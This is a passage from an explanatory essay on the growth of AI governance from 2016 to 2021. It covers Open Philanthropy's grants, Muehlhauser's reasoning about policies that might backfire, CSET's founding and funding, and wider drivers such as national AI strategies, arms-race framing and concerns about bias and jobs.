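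The six grants from 2020 include $450,000 for GovAI. Good Ventures' *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* puts the scholarships for people entering AI policy at $593,540, after recipients returned $700. The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, got $368,440 to continue a seminar series, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists two grants, of $116,744 and $24,350, for Paul Scharre's work at the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy also offered the World Economic Forum up to $50,000 for a workshop on AI policies that might lead to future prosperity. Because these amounts vary so much, a count of grants treats the $24,350 for Scharre's work the same as the $55 million for CSET.

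Open Philanthropy's spending on governance looks larger if grants with mixed purposes are included. In March 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Muehlhauser put the governance share between 35 and 90 per cent, which implies $10.5 million to $27 million. Even the lower figure is more than double the $4.3 million total for the ten grants in the table other than CSET's. But OpenAI mostly did technical research at the time. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, the grant also began a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Muehlhauser's estimate makes most sense if he counted that influence as governance.

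Muehlhauser explained that annual spending varied so much because it depended on how much time the staff had and especially on which opportunities they happened to find. The swings look even larger because foundations count each grant towards the year of the award. OpenAI, for example, received its money over three years, and UCLA hired fellows for three years.

This makes it hard to infer Open Philanthropy's beliefs from its grant totals. Muehlhauser's explanation is that a foundation with little staff time may find one very large opportunity in one year and a dozen small ones in the next, while its opinions stay the same. That is a more believable reason for the increase in the number of grants in 2020 than the idea that Christiano's and Grace's essays on gradual takeoff, published two years earlier, slowly changed readers' minds and led them to give money.

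### What the recipients did

Most of the money supported research, meetings and people. At UCLA's law school, Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows, publish papers and hold workshops, according to Good Ventures' *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. The Wilson Center's first grant was $400,000 over two years for policy seminars. Its aims were to inform decisions in Washington and to find influential experts and help them take part, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant announcement, *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*.

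In 2016, Open Philanthropy made only one grant that was mostly for governance, to George Mason University for Hanson's work. It also gave Grace's AI Impacts grants in 2016 and 2018 that were in substantial part for governance. A defender of the takeoff explanation could cite these grants as support, since Hanson and Grace were among the earliest recipients and among the best-known sceptics of a sudden jump.

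But Open Philanthropy could fund research on a scenario without believing in it. It also gave much larger sums to the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director leaned towards a faster takeoff. In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen say that the organisation funded many people who disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them, and considered this a strength. The early grants fit that description quite well.

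Muehlhauser would support work on immediate problems if he thought it had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, even if the people doing it had no interest in that subject. He observed that few people in AI governance were interested, because the issues were speculative and lay beyond the period most organisations plan for. A growing list of grants is therefore evidence of what a handful of people at the foundation believed, but hardly any evidence of what the recipients believed.

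The funding continued through 2021. Leaving CSET aside, the main governance grants that year were:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Research and training new researchers, over two years | $2,537,600 |
| Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation | Scenarios in which AI affects strategic stability | $365,361 |
| Wilson Center | AI policy training | $291,214 |
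| Center for a New American Security | A working group on military AI, over 18 months | $101,187 |

These grants total about $3.3 million, of which GovAI received more than three-quarters. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* describes the GovAI grant as support for research and for a "talent pipeline" of newcomers. The military working group was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent miscalculation between countries, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. Amodei had raised a similar worry in 2015. Stanford's grant followed earlier support from September 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*.

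Open Philanthropy kept funding technical work as it added governance. For April 2021, the month of the Wilson Center's training grant, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1.3 million for a new class of AI fellows and $250,000 for machine-learning research at Cambridge. We would expect this from a funder who thought transformative AI might come soon and wanted several kinds of preparation.

### Grants that could backfire

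Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with an example of what he hoped philanthropy might achieve. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear sites. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced a report on the danger by Ash Carter and others. Carter presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. The programme they created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

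The story appeals to a foundation because a small amount of research reached the right people just when they needed it. But Carter and his colleagues also had the advantage that almost everyone could agree stray nuclear weapons should be secured. Muehlhauser thought AI governance had few goals like that, and he cautioned that he was not comparing AI with loose warheads or calling for urgent arms control.

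He called the difficulty "sign uncertainty", meaning that a policy might succeed and still make things worse. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources or leave too little time to solve the safety and governance problems.

He showed the effect on a grant's value with an invented example. A $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is

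(0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units,

at a cost of $25,000 per unit. Another grant has the same chance of success, a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing, and a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is

(0.4 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units,

so each unit costs $50,000.

The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but its expected benefit per dollar is only half that of the first. If Open Philanthropy would pay at most, say, $40,000 per unit, it would make the first grant and reject the second. If the chance of harm rose to 40 per cent, the expected benefit would fall to zero. A foundation that can tolerate many failures may therefore still have to turn down a project with a moderate chance of backfiring. In 2016, Karnofsky had worried that talking about misuse would backfire in this way by bringing on bad regulation.

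Muehlhauser was more often unsure what would help in AI governance than in technical alignment research, and this uncertainty shaped what he funded. A campaign for a law may have little or no expected value if nobody knows whether the law would help, but it is still useful to research which laws would help and to prepare people to act on the findings. He favoured studies of how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, and training for officials on subjects such as technological competition between great powers.

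He made exceptions for a few goals he thought were clearly good, and was willing to fund advocacy as well as research on them. One was better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI, meaning strong grounds for confidence that a system will behave as intended. Another was getting more people to understand how difficult it is to gain that assurance.

Research and training can backfire as well. A scholarship holder may defend a harmful policy in an influential job, and a general may buy more military AI after reading a paper about it. Waiting is also risky, as Flynn's critic had pointed out in 2017, because less careful people will advise governments in the meantime. Muehlhauser accepted that it was usually somewhat uncertain whether even the governance work he most admired would do more good than harm. His preference makes sense if trained people are more likely than not to correct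 their mistakes, which is plausible but hard to check.

Firm beliefs about takeoff would have settled some of these questions. A funder sure of a gradual takeoff with many competitors could have picked policies for that world and paid people to promote them. But Muehlhauser said that his expectations about which goals would help were still "in a great deal of flux". He also pointed out a danger that involves no takeoff. If the United States and Russia used even quite limited AI systems in nuclear command, the result could in theory be an accidental war that did damage on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He hoped this was very unlikely.

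### More money than places to spend it

By 2021 Muehlhauser was struggling to spend money on AI governance as fast as he wanted. Speaking for himself rather than Open Philanthropy, he blamed three bottlenecks. The first was a shortage of longtermists. He guessed there were only a few thousand in the world, based on an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents put the long-term future first. Few of them had the skills or the desire to work on AI policy. As far as he knew, most of his governance grants had gone to people who were not longtermists and might never have heard of longtermism.

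The second bottleneck was that nobody knew which goals to give them. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with other experienced people in the field, but they could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, or how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He suspected there was even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because newcomers had brought more opinions.

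Outside researchers might have helped answer such questions, but the third bottleneck made this difficult. Muehlhauser found it hard to design projects that would be useful to longtermists if the people doing them thought about the issues differently. For example, a security scholar and a longtermist might both study an AI arms race but want to know quite different things about it.

One reader thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic about the second problem. The reader believed hardly anyone had seriously tried to list possible goals, map out near-term futures or run planning exercises, so the work was neglected and might be quite manageable. Muehlhauser had already warned that several people, including himself, had tried and had little to show for it. Both could be right if the earlier attempts were small and informal.

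Muehlhauser advised using the delay to gain experience and credibility. He thought these would matter most in a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make many of the decisions that determine how transformative AI turns out. If such a period came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last 2 to 15 years. He thought national security officials, leading technology companies and perhaps a few chip manufacturers would have the most influence.

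These guesses are the closest Muehlhauser came to stating a view of takeoff. They give the takeoff explanation some support, because 2 to 15 years is long enough for governments to act and he expected officials to matter. But a crunch time is not quite the same as a takeoff, since it could begin before AI reaches human level and end before AI is far beyond it. Muehlhauser made the guesses in 2021, after all the grants on his list, as part of his advice on choosing a career. He offered no argument for them and did not use them to explain past funding.

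### The account from 2025

Berger and Oehlsen's description of the early programme in their 2025 essay mostly matches the older documents. They give the 2016 estimate of a 10 per cent chance by 2036, which they recall felt very bold, and quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and acceleration. They say this uncertainty led Open Philanthropy to concentrate on academic research, new institutions and training, and the grants support this.

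Their summary makes the programme look a little more settled than it was. In 2016 Karnofsky was more confident in technical research than in policy, and only one grant that year was almost entirely for governance. He also thought regulation would probably be unhelpful at the time, a more definite view than the passage from 2020 suggests. By 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure whether regulation would help or hurt. Berger and Oehlsen now believe that governments have many tools they "can and should use right now" against the worst risks, though they remain sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

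Their 2025 essay also gives speed more weight than the 2016 posts did. They recall being worried about "the risks posed by rapid AI development", which could mean a fast takeoff or simply a technology improving quickly. Their current concerns include rapid changes that strain institutions, alongside misuse and loss of control. In 2016, Karnofsky had mentioned rapid progress only as something that could make other risks worse. The argument in the 2016 posts relies much more on the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years than on fear of a fast takeoff, though someone who read only the 2025 essay might conclude that this fear lay behind the first grants.

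## How and why was CSET founded?

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, a think tank on security and emerging technology that would focus first on AI. CSET became part of the university's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and Georgetown announced it as the largest centre for AI and policy in the United States. CSET wrote for officials in Washington and concentrated on national security, whereas GovAI asked broad global questions.

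This grant was much larger than all the other early governance grants with known amounts combined, so the reasons for it matter more than the reasons for any other.

### Matheny, Toner and the founding team

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. When Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, he became a commissioner.

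Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about Matheny, and concluded that they respected him. It also liked that he had earlier worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research into growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money, and that he paid unusual attention to the dangers of new technology. It knew of nobody else who combined these qualities with such strong government experience.

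Most of his founding team also came from government or security studies. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's unit for openly available information. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. None of the biographies Open Philanthropy published mentions technical research on AI safety. The team had never worked in that field, so their move into AI governance was not the result of changing their minds about takeoff.

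Helen Toner, the director of strategy, was much closer to the funder. She is an Australian with a degree in chemical engineering, and had worked at Open Philanthropy as an analyst, advising officials and grantmakers on AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of GovAI. While there, she heard about the chance to work with Matheny in Washington and took it. She had been interested in AI and national security for several years because the subject seemed important and relatively concrete. She described these years in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published in July, six months after CSET opened.

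Toner's career shows how closely the funder, GovAI and CSET were connected. She also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had 26 authors. To a fair extent, one small circle founded and paid for both GovAI and CSET, so we shouldn't treat GovAI's growth and CSET's founding as independent signs that people were turning to governance.

### Demand in Washington

When Wiblin asked how CSET started, Toner mainly credited demand for analysis of AI. She said officials had to respond to many subjects at once and struggled to tell good analysis of AI from oversimplified clichés. She also credited Matheny's willingness to lead the centre and Georgetown's willingness to house it, since the university already had security experts and connections to people in power. In Georgetown's announcement, Matheny likewise said demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than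 the supply".

Some people saw no need for a whole centre. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner recalled, years later, people asking whether a "whole organization" on the subject meant something like four people. Her recollection is compatible with what she and Matheny said in 2019. Officials may have wanted a good briefing on AI without imagining that 30 people could work on such briefings full-time.

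CSET's founders also considered other technologies. They decided against starting with biotechnology partly because they admired the work of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and did not want to duplicate it. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were possible later topics. Toner expected AI to remain important, but said that if interest in it faded, as interest in blockchain had, CSET could move to another topic.

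People who expected an imminent takeoff would be unlikely to plan for AI becoming irrelevant within two years. But Toner was describing how CSET would choose its work, and the founders could be flexible about that even though their money came from a programme that Open Philanthropy had set up specifically to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

### Superiority and safety

In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected governments to face more frequent demands for action, such as large spending decisions or new regulation, if AI research continued to advance quickly. Such action could make AI much safer or much more dangerous, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Policymakers would therefore need good information and advice, and Open Philanthropy thought CSET's team was uniquely well placed to provide them.

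It also worried that security officials concentrated too much on having better technology than other countries. It took this criticism from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who made the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security.

The American military wants superior technology partly because it deters enemies from attacking. Danzig accepted this, but pointed out that deterrence can prevent only deliberate attacks, not accidents. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. As more countries acquire complex systems, those systems interact in more ways that nobody planned. Danzig concluded that pursuing superiority should be expected to make a loss of control more likely.

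Some of these dangers are what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any one part. His example was the First World War. Toner described a version of this idea in her interview, though she warned that she had not checked the history. She said that once one army began moving troops to the front by train, its neighbours had to mobilise too, and it became very hard for anybody to stop. This would have led to war even if every railway had worked perfectly.

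Danzig doubted that keeping "humans in the loop" would help much, and expected it to help less over time. He wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it planned for attacks, and to design systems that could recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country released by accident could harm Americans.

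Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about Danzig's report. An IARPA programme manager spoke at the report's launch in June 2018, according to CNAS. So Open Philanthropy and people at IARPA, Matheny's agency, knew the report's argument months before CSET opened. The argument applies to synthetic biology and autonomous weapons as much as to AI, and someone could accept it without having any view on whether machines will reach human level or rapidly improve themselves afterwards.

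### Would a grant page have mentioned takeoff?

Open Philanthropy's page explaining the grant doesn't discuss takeoff speed or estimate when transformative AI might arrive, though it refers readers to the organisation's earlier writing, in which Karnofsky's 20-year estimate was a major reason for working on AI. The remark about AI research continuing to progress quickly is about "the coming years", and Open Philanthropy didn't say what it expected once machines matched people.

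This is weaker evidence against the takeoff explanation than it may seem, because CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication and were about to seek the trust of generals and members of Congress. Toner told Wiblin that people in Washington had "a healthy skepticism" about AI that could reason generally and learn to do almost anything. Discussing an intelligence explosion publicly could have made a new think tank look eccentric.

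The CSET page omits at least one of the funder's motives. It mentions long-term outcomes but not longtermism, though Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, later described Open Philanthropy's AI work as part of its "longtermism-motivated portfolio" in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. If Open Philanthropy left longtermism out because officials would read the page, it could have left out takeoff too.

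However, when Open Philanthropy wrote publicly about AI risk in general in 2015 and 2016, it discussed surprisingly rapid progress but gave it only a small part in its reasoning. For a private conviction about takeoff to explain the grant, it would have to have become much more important by January 2019. That could have happened after the essays of February 2018, but nothing in the case for the grant suggests it.

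CSET expected to spend several months on each major report, so it could not produce one during a takeoff that lasted a week. A defender of the takeoff explanation might therefore reply that the case assumes a gradual transition, in which governments have time to make decisions. But officials who had already learned to worry about accidents would be useful in a fast takeoff too. Open Philanthropy also feared "use it or lose it" attacks, in which a country strikes first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits, and sudden advances in AI would probably make that fear worse.

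Toner thought electricity was a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI gradually improves much of a country's software. Wiblin answered that this comparison made him doubt whether anybody could do much about AI's long-term effects. He imagined a group in the late nineteenth century trying to manage the security implications of electricity, and wasn't sure it would have achieved anything.

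Toner thought such a group might have worked out how faster communication between commanders and their units would change war, but she said she had not studied the question much. Her comparison was mostly about how armies and companies adopt AI, not about the transition from human-level AI to far more capable systems. Even so, Wiblin found governance less promising when he pictured AI as a gradual change, which goes against the usual argument that gradual change makes governance more attractive.

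### What could go wrong

Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" but published several reasons it might fail. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so CSET might be starting too early to give policymakers useful advice. It might also draw attention to AI as a security problem and prompt regulation that did more harm than good, as Karnofsky had worried in 2016, though Open Philanthropy expected CSET to be careful about this. Because so much depended on Matheny, Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

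These doubts concerned the centre's whole purpose, but the funder still committed $55 million. It described its approach as "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures to get a few very large successes. It also said that a new centre needs a long commitment to get started, which helps explain the grant's size.

Wiblin raised a related objection, that government is too chaotic for anyone to predict whether advice will help or hurt. Toner agreed that this ruled out grand plans with many steps. But she thought agencies were going to act on AI anyway, and that overworked officials would make better choices if somebody had worked out specific options for them. Her model of success was RAND, the research organisation that helped the American government think through nuclear deterrence early in the Cold War.

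### Early advice

CSET's early advice was often about what the government should avoid doing. In June 2019 Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission had sent her questions in advance, and she took many of her answers from reports her colleagues were still drafting.

She mainly argued that officials should not treat AI like a rocket design they could keep inside the country. Researchers publish most advances openly, and many would move abroad if the government restricted their work. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence about policy, to see whether it still made sense. She also showed the commission a chart of inventors' migration. By her reading, the United States had a net gain of about 190,000 inventors, while China had a net loss of about 50,000. Inventors are not the same as AI researchers,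 but two machine-learning students she knew in Beijing had told her something similar. Both took it for granted that the best internships were at American companies.

One of CSET's first large projects studied how the United States could attract and keep AI experts. Its researchers focused on changes to work visas and green cards that agencies could make without new legislation, because Congress tends to turn even a small immigration bill into a fight over the whole system. CSET also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build a national facility for testing AI products and develop technical standards for safety and reliability.

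CSET's data team collected published papers, job advertisements and CVs. The founders suspected that intelligence agencies overlooked this material because it was public.

CSET chose many of its topics by asking officials what they wanted to know, as the explanation based on general interest in AI predicts. That explanation fits CSET's research better than the takeoff explanation does. But it explains less about the funder, which was willing to support work on immediate problems because of its possible long-term effects.

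In his 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's governance grants, Muehlhauser listed two early CSET reports among the work he found helpful: a 2019 report by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on ways for rival powers to cooperate on AI, and a 2020 study by Saif Khan of computer chip supply chains. He suspected that each had improved the chances of a good outcome from transformative AI, though presumably only very slightly. He had investigated the grant that paid for CSET, so he was not a neutral judge.

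Other early work dealt with accidents, as Danzig would have wanted. In June 2020 Toner and Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, called machine learning "a risky choice" where the stakes are high. CSET then began a series of short introductions to technical AI safety and published a brief on how malfunctions do more harm as more people rely on AI, according to CSET's *Helen Toner* page. A few years earlier, hardly anyone had written about these subjects for defence officials.

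By August 2021 CSET had listed reports by the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service that cited its research. This shows that people in government read the research, but CSET did not say which findings they used or whether the research changed any decisions. The commission's citation is less impressive than the others because Matheny was a commissioner.

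CSET's second aim was to train people who understood both machine learning and government. The results of this are easier to see, since by the same date former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

### The grants of 2021

Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more grants before ChatGPT came out. It described the January 2021 grant as an addition to its original support, particularly for work on AI and security. It gave the same purpose for a much larger grant that August, of $38.92 million over three years.

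| Date | Grant to CSET | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| January 2021 | $8 million | $63 million |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | $101.92 million |

The final total is consistent with CSET's statement that it had more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. But CSET also said that Open Philanthropy had just increased its grant by $42 million, which doesn't match any figure in the table. That amount is about $3.1 million more than the August grant and $4.9 million less than the two 2021 grants combined.

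CSET probably meant the August increase. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, calls the $42 million the centre's third round of funding, so the $8 million must have been the second. The extra $3.1 million may be money that Open Philanthropy recorded separately, but CSET's announcement does not explain it. The difference is too small to change the overall account of CSET's funding. Longterm Wiki's figure of $15 million for the founding grant is wrong.

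By then, CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports. GovAI's core team had ten people that October. Serious institutional work on AI policy was therefore under way more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

### After Matheny

Matheny left in 2021 for jobs in the White House science office and on the National Security Council, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy had named him as CSET's leader when it announced the January grant, but it removed this from the grant description in August, when Murdick was already director.

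Open Philanthropy gave CSET nearly $39 million after Matheny left, though it may have reconsidered its support first. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new money showed the model worked. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the size of the grant supports his claim. The change of director was less of a break than Open Philanthropy might have feared in 2019, because Murdick had been on the founding team and, like Matheny, had worked at IARPA.

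Toner succeeded Murdick as interim executive director in September 2025 and had dropped "interim" from her title by August 2026. She still advises Congress and testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. CSET was advertising for someone to lead its research on national security uses of AI that September, according to its *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*.

CSET's sources of money have become more varied. Open Philanthropy is the only donor that has given $10 million or more, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*, but it is not among the 2025 donors listed in CSET's (2026) annual report. The largest gifts that year came from Google's charitable arm and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Danzig and the chip company NVIDIA made small donations. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were meant to last until 2025, so its absence from the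 list doesn't show that it had decided to stop supporting CSET.

China and the American military remain CSET's main subjects. In 2025 its researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to see which companies supply AI to the Chinese armed forces. But CSET has taken up questions it once avoided. In 2019 Toner said that AI capable of general reasoning was interesting to read about at weekends but "not really something that's in our wheelhouse". In the summer of 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on whether AI could take over AI research, the mechanism behind most arguments for a fast takeoff. The experts disagreed strongly, and CSET set out to identify what data might settle the question.

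## What else was driving interest in AI governance at the time?

The officials who wanted CSET's advice were a small share of the people who took up AI policy between 2016 and 2021. Legislators, companies, universities and campaigners in dozens of countries also took it up, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If their work grew as quickly as the work Open Philanthropy funded, we don't need beliefs about takeoff to explain the growth of AI governance in general, though such beliefs might still explain why particular people joined the field.

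### How fast did the wider field grow?

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes yearly statistics on AI. For its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), researchers searched the laws of 25 countries for the words "artificial intelligence". They also counted AI bills in the US Congress and mentions of AI in congressional legislation, committee reports and research reports. The ethics chapter counts work accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithms. The last row of the table gives GovAI's staff numbers for comparison.

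| Measure | Early figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laws mentioning AI, 25 countries | 1 (2016) | 18 (2021) | 18 times |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 1 (2015) | 130 (2021) | 130 times |
| Mentions of AI in US congressional records | 17 (2015–16) | 506 (2019–20) | 30 times |
| Accepted work at FAccT | 71 (2018) | 302 (2021) | 4 times |
| GovAI's core team | 5 (2018) | 10 (October 2021) | 2 times |

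GovAI turned away most applicants, so its staff numbers understate interest in its work. CSET grew from zero to more than 50 staff in under three years. Even so, people concerned with extreme risk were not clearly expanding their governance work faster than everyone else.

Congress had barely mentioned AI in 2015 and 2016, when Karnofsky made it a priority and Dafoe set up his group at Yale. When CSET opened in 2019, the records of the previous Congress contained 149 mentions of AI. General political interest therefore explains CSET's founding better than it explains Karnofsky's and Dafoe's earlier decisions.

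The counts also exaggerate how much governing was happening. One of the British laws is a 2020 spending act that let the exam regulator look into using AI to mark exams. A Canadian law authorised a payment for AI research. Only 3 of the 130 bills proposed in Congress in 2021 passed, and any growth from a single bill looks large. Stanford HAI labels the FAccT figures as papers but discusses them as numbers of authors, so the rate of growth is more reliable than the totals.

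Policy papers are closer to the work GovAI and CSET did. Stanford HAI tracked 55 American organisations and counted papers that made specific recommendations to policymakers. The yearly number tripled after 2018, peaking at 273 in 2020 and falling to 210 in 2021. The leading topics in 2021 included innovation, ethics, and a combined category of privacy, safety and security. CSET had produced more than 120 reports by August 2021, so Open Philanthropy's money may account for some of this growth too.

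### Deep learning and its products

Miles Brundage, who led the work on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the growth of the field for his doctorate. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) wrote that discussion of AI's effects on society had increased substantially since roughly 2012, when deep learning began to rival people at recognising images, translating and transcribing speech. He thought this progress had partly inspired the discussion. Researchers he and his supervisor, David Guston, interviewed agreed that technical progress helped explain the new interest.

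Academics had been able to publish on questions about responsibility and control in AI in *AI & Society* since 1987 and in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* since 1992, but neither journal became central to the later debate. Brundage suspected that their momentum had stalled because few people felt any urgency. By the time interest grew, companies were selling products that raised these questions. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, for example, newspapers around the world covered the mistake.

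AI was growing quickly in both industry and universities. People filed more than 30 times as many AI patents in 2021 as in 2015, according to Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index* (2022). In North America, the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 44 per cent in 2010 to 66 per cent in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). At the 18 universities that replied to a survey for the same report, the number of permanent or tenure-track academics working mainly on AI rose from 105 to 167 in four academic years. With so many more people building, selling and studying AI, we would expect more people to work on its consequences, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

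Deep learning also influenced people who did worry about extreme risk. Berger and Oehlsen recall that Open Philanthropy based its 2016 estimate of timelines partly on the rate of progress at the time. Technical progress is therefore part of the timelines explanation, because it was one reason people's timelines became shorter. Like AlphaGo's victory, it is much weaker evidence about takeoff than about timelines.

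### Rivalry between states

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. Stanford HAI counted 32 countries that had published one by December 2020 and another 22 that were preparing theirs. It included only documents that aimed to support AI development while maximising its benefits to society, so these were plans for promoting AI at least as much as for governing it. Canada set aside 125 million Canadian dollars (about US$97 million), France €1.5 billion up to 2022, and Germany €3 billion up to 2025. Canada's sum alone exceeds the $59.3 million in early Open Philanthropy governance grants with known amounts, though Canada spent its money mainly on research and training.

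China's 2017 plan was among the most ambitious national AI strategies. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the country's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in fields such as drones and image recognition by 2025. By 2030, it wanted China to be the main centre of AI innovation. The plan also covered ethical norms and national security. American officials had reason to pay attention when a rival set goals like these with deadlines. Jeffrey Ding's study of the plan was one of GovAI's most widely read early reports.

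The Trump administration launched its American AI Initiative in 2019, promising research funding, technical standards and a better-trained workforce, but Stanford HAI found that the initiative lacked a timeline and other practical details. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, of which Matheny was a member, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

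Many people in these years quoted Vladimir Putin's remark to Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Some journalists took it as a threat. But in the same talk he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and he promised that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries (Associated Press, 2017). Putin may not have meant the promise, but leaving it out makes the remark sound much more like a declaration of an arms race than it was.

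Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, connected Putin's warning about monopoly to Bostrom's and Musk's fear that superintelligence might develop too quickly for competitors to keep up. Meyer made this connection himself. In the passages he and the Associated Press quoted, Putin talked about power and threats but not about how quickly AI would improve, and a country can fear a rival's lead without believing in a fast takeoff.

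Talk of an arms race gave researchers something to study as well. Brundage asked whether such a race, if there was one, would be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or some other situation known from game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each get 4 points if both develop AI carefully and 2 points if both rush. A country that is careful while the other rushes gets nothing. The answer then depends on what the country that rushes alone receives:

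- If it gets 5 points, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is better whatever the other country does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0.
- If it gets 3 points, the race is a stag hunt. Each country prefers to be careful as long as it trusts the other to be careful too, because 4 is more than 3.

Inspections and other ways of building trust could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing countries that rush. This is a governance problem at any takeoff speed, though a country that expects a decisive strategic advantage will presumably value developing advanced AI alone more highly.

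Rivalry helps explain why officials wanted advice and why CSET focused on China. It explains the interest at Oxford less well, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a race between AI projects before any country published a national AI strategy.

### Bias, surveillance and work

Other people were worried about what AI was already doing. Researchers found biases in search engines, image recognition, software for sorting job applications, and systems used to decide where police should patrol. They built a field around fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that publications on fairness and transparency had increased fivefold in four years.

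Companies and governments responded with statements of principle. Stanford HAI reported that the AI Ethics Lab in Boston had found 117 such documents from 2015 to 2020, more than a third of them from a single year. Private companies published the most, including IBM, Google and Facebook in 2018. Critics complained that most of the principles were vague and non-binding. A company can publish principles without changing its products, so the number of documents is better evidence that organisations felt pressure than that they did much about it.

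Two intergovernmental efforts went further. In May 2019, 42 countries, including the United States, adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) non-binding principles for fair, transparent, safe and accountable AI. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act. The draft would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, including hiring, credit and policing. The Commission sorted AI systems mainly by use, so it could write these rules without taking a position on takeoff.

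Fear of unemployment had drawn the Obama administration into the subject even earlier. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out that October, and a follow-up White House report called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who lost out from automation. The council had also considered superintelligence, but decided that long-term worries about it "should have little impact on current policy", a passage reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). This is unusually clear evidence that a government could become interested in AI policy after considering and setting aside the arguments about superintelligence.

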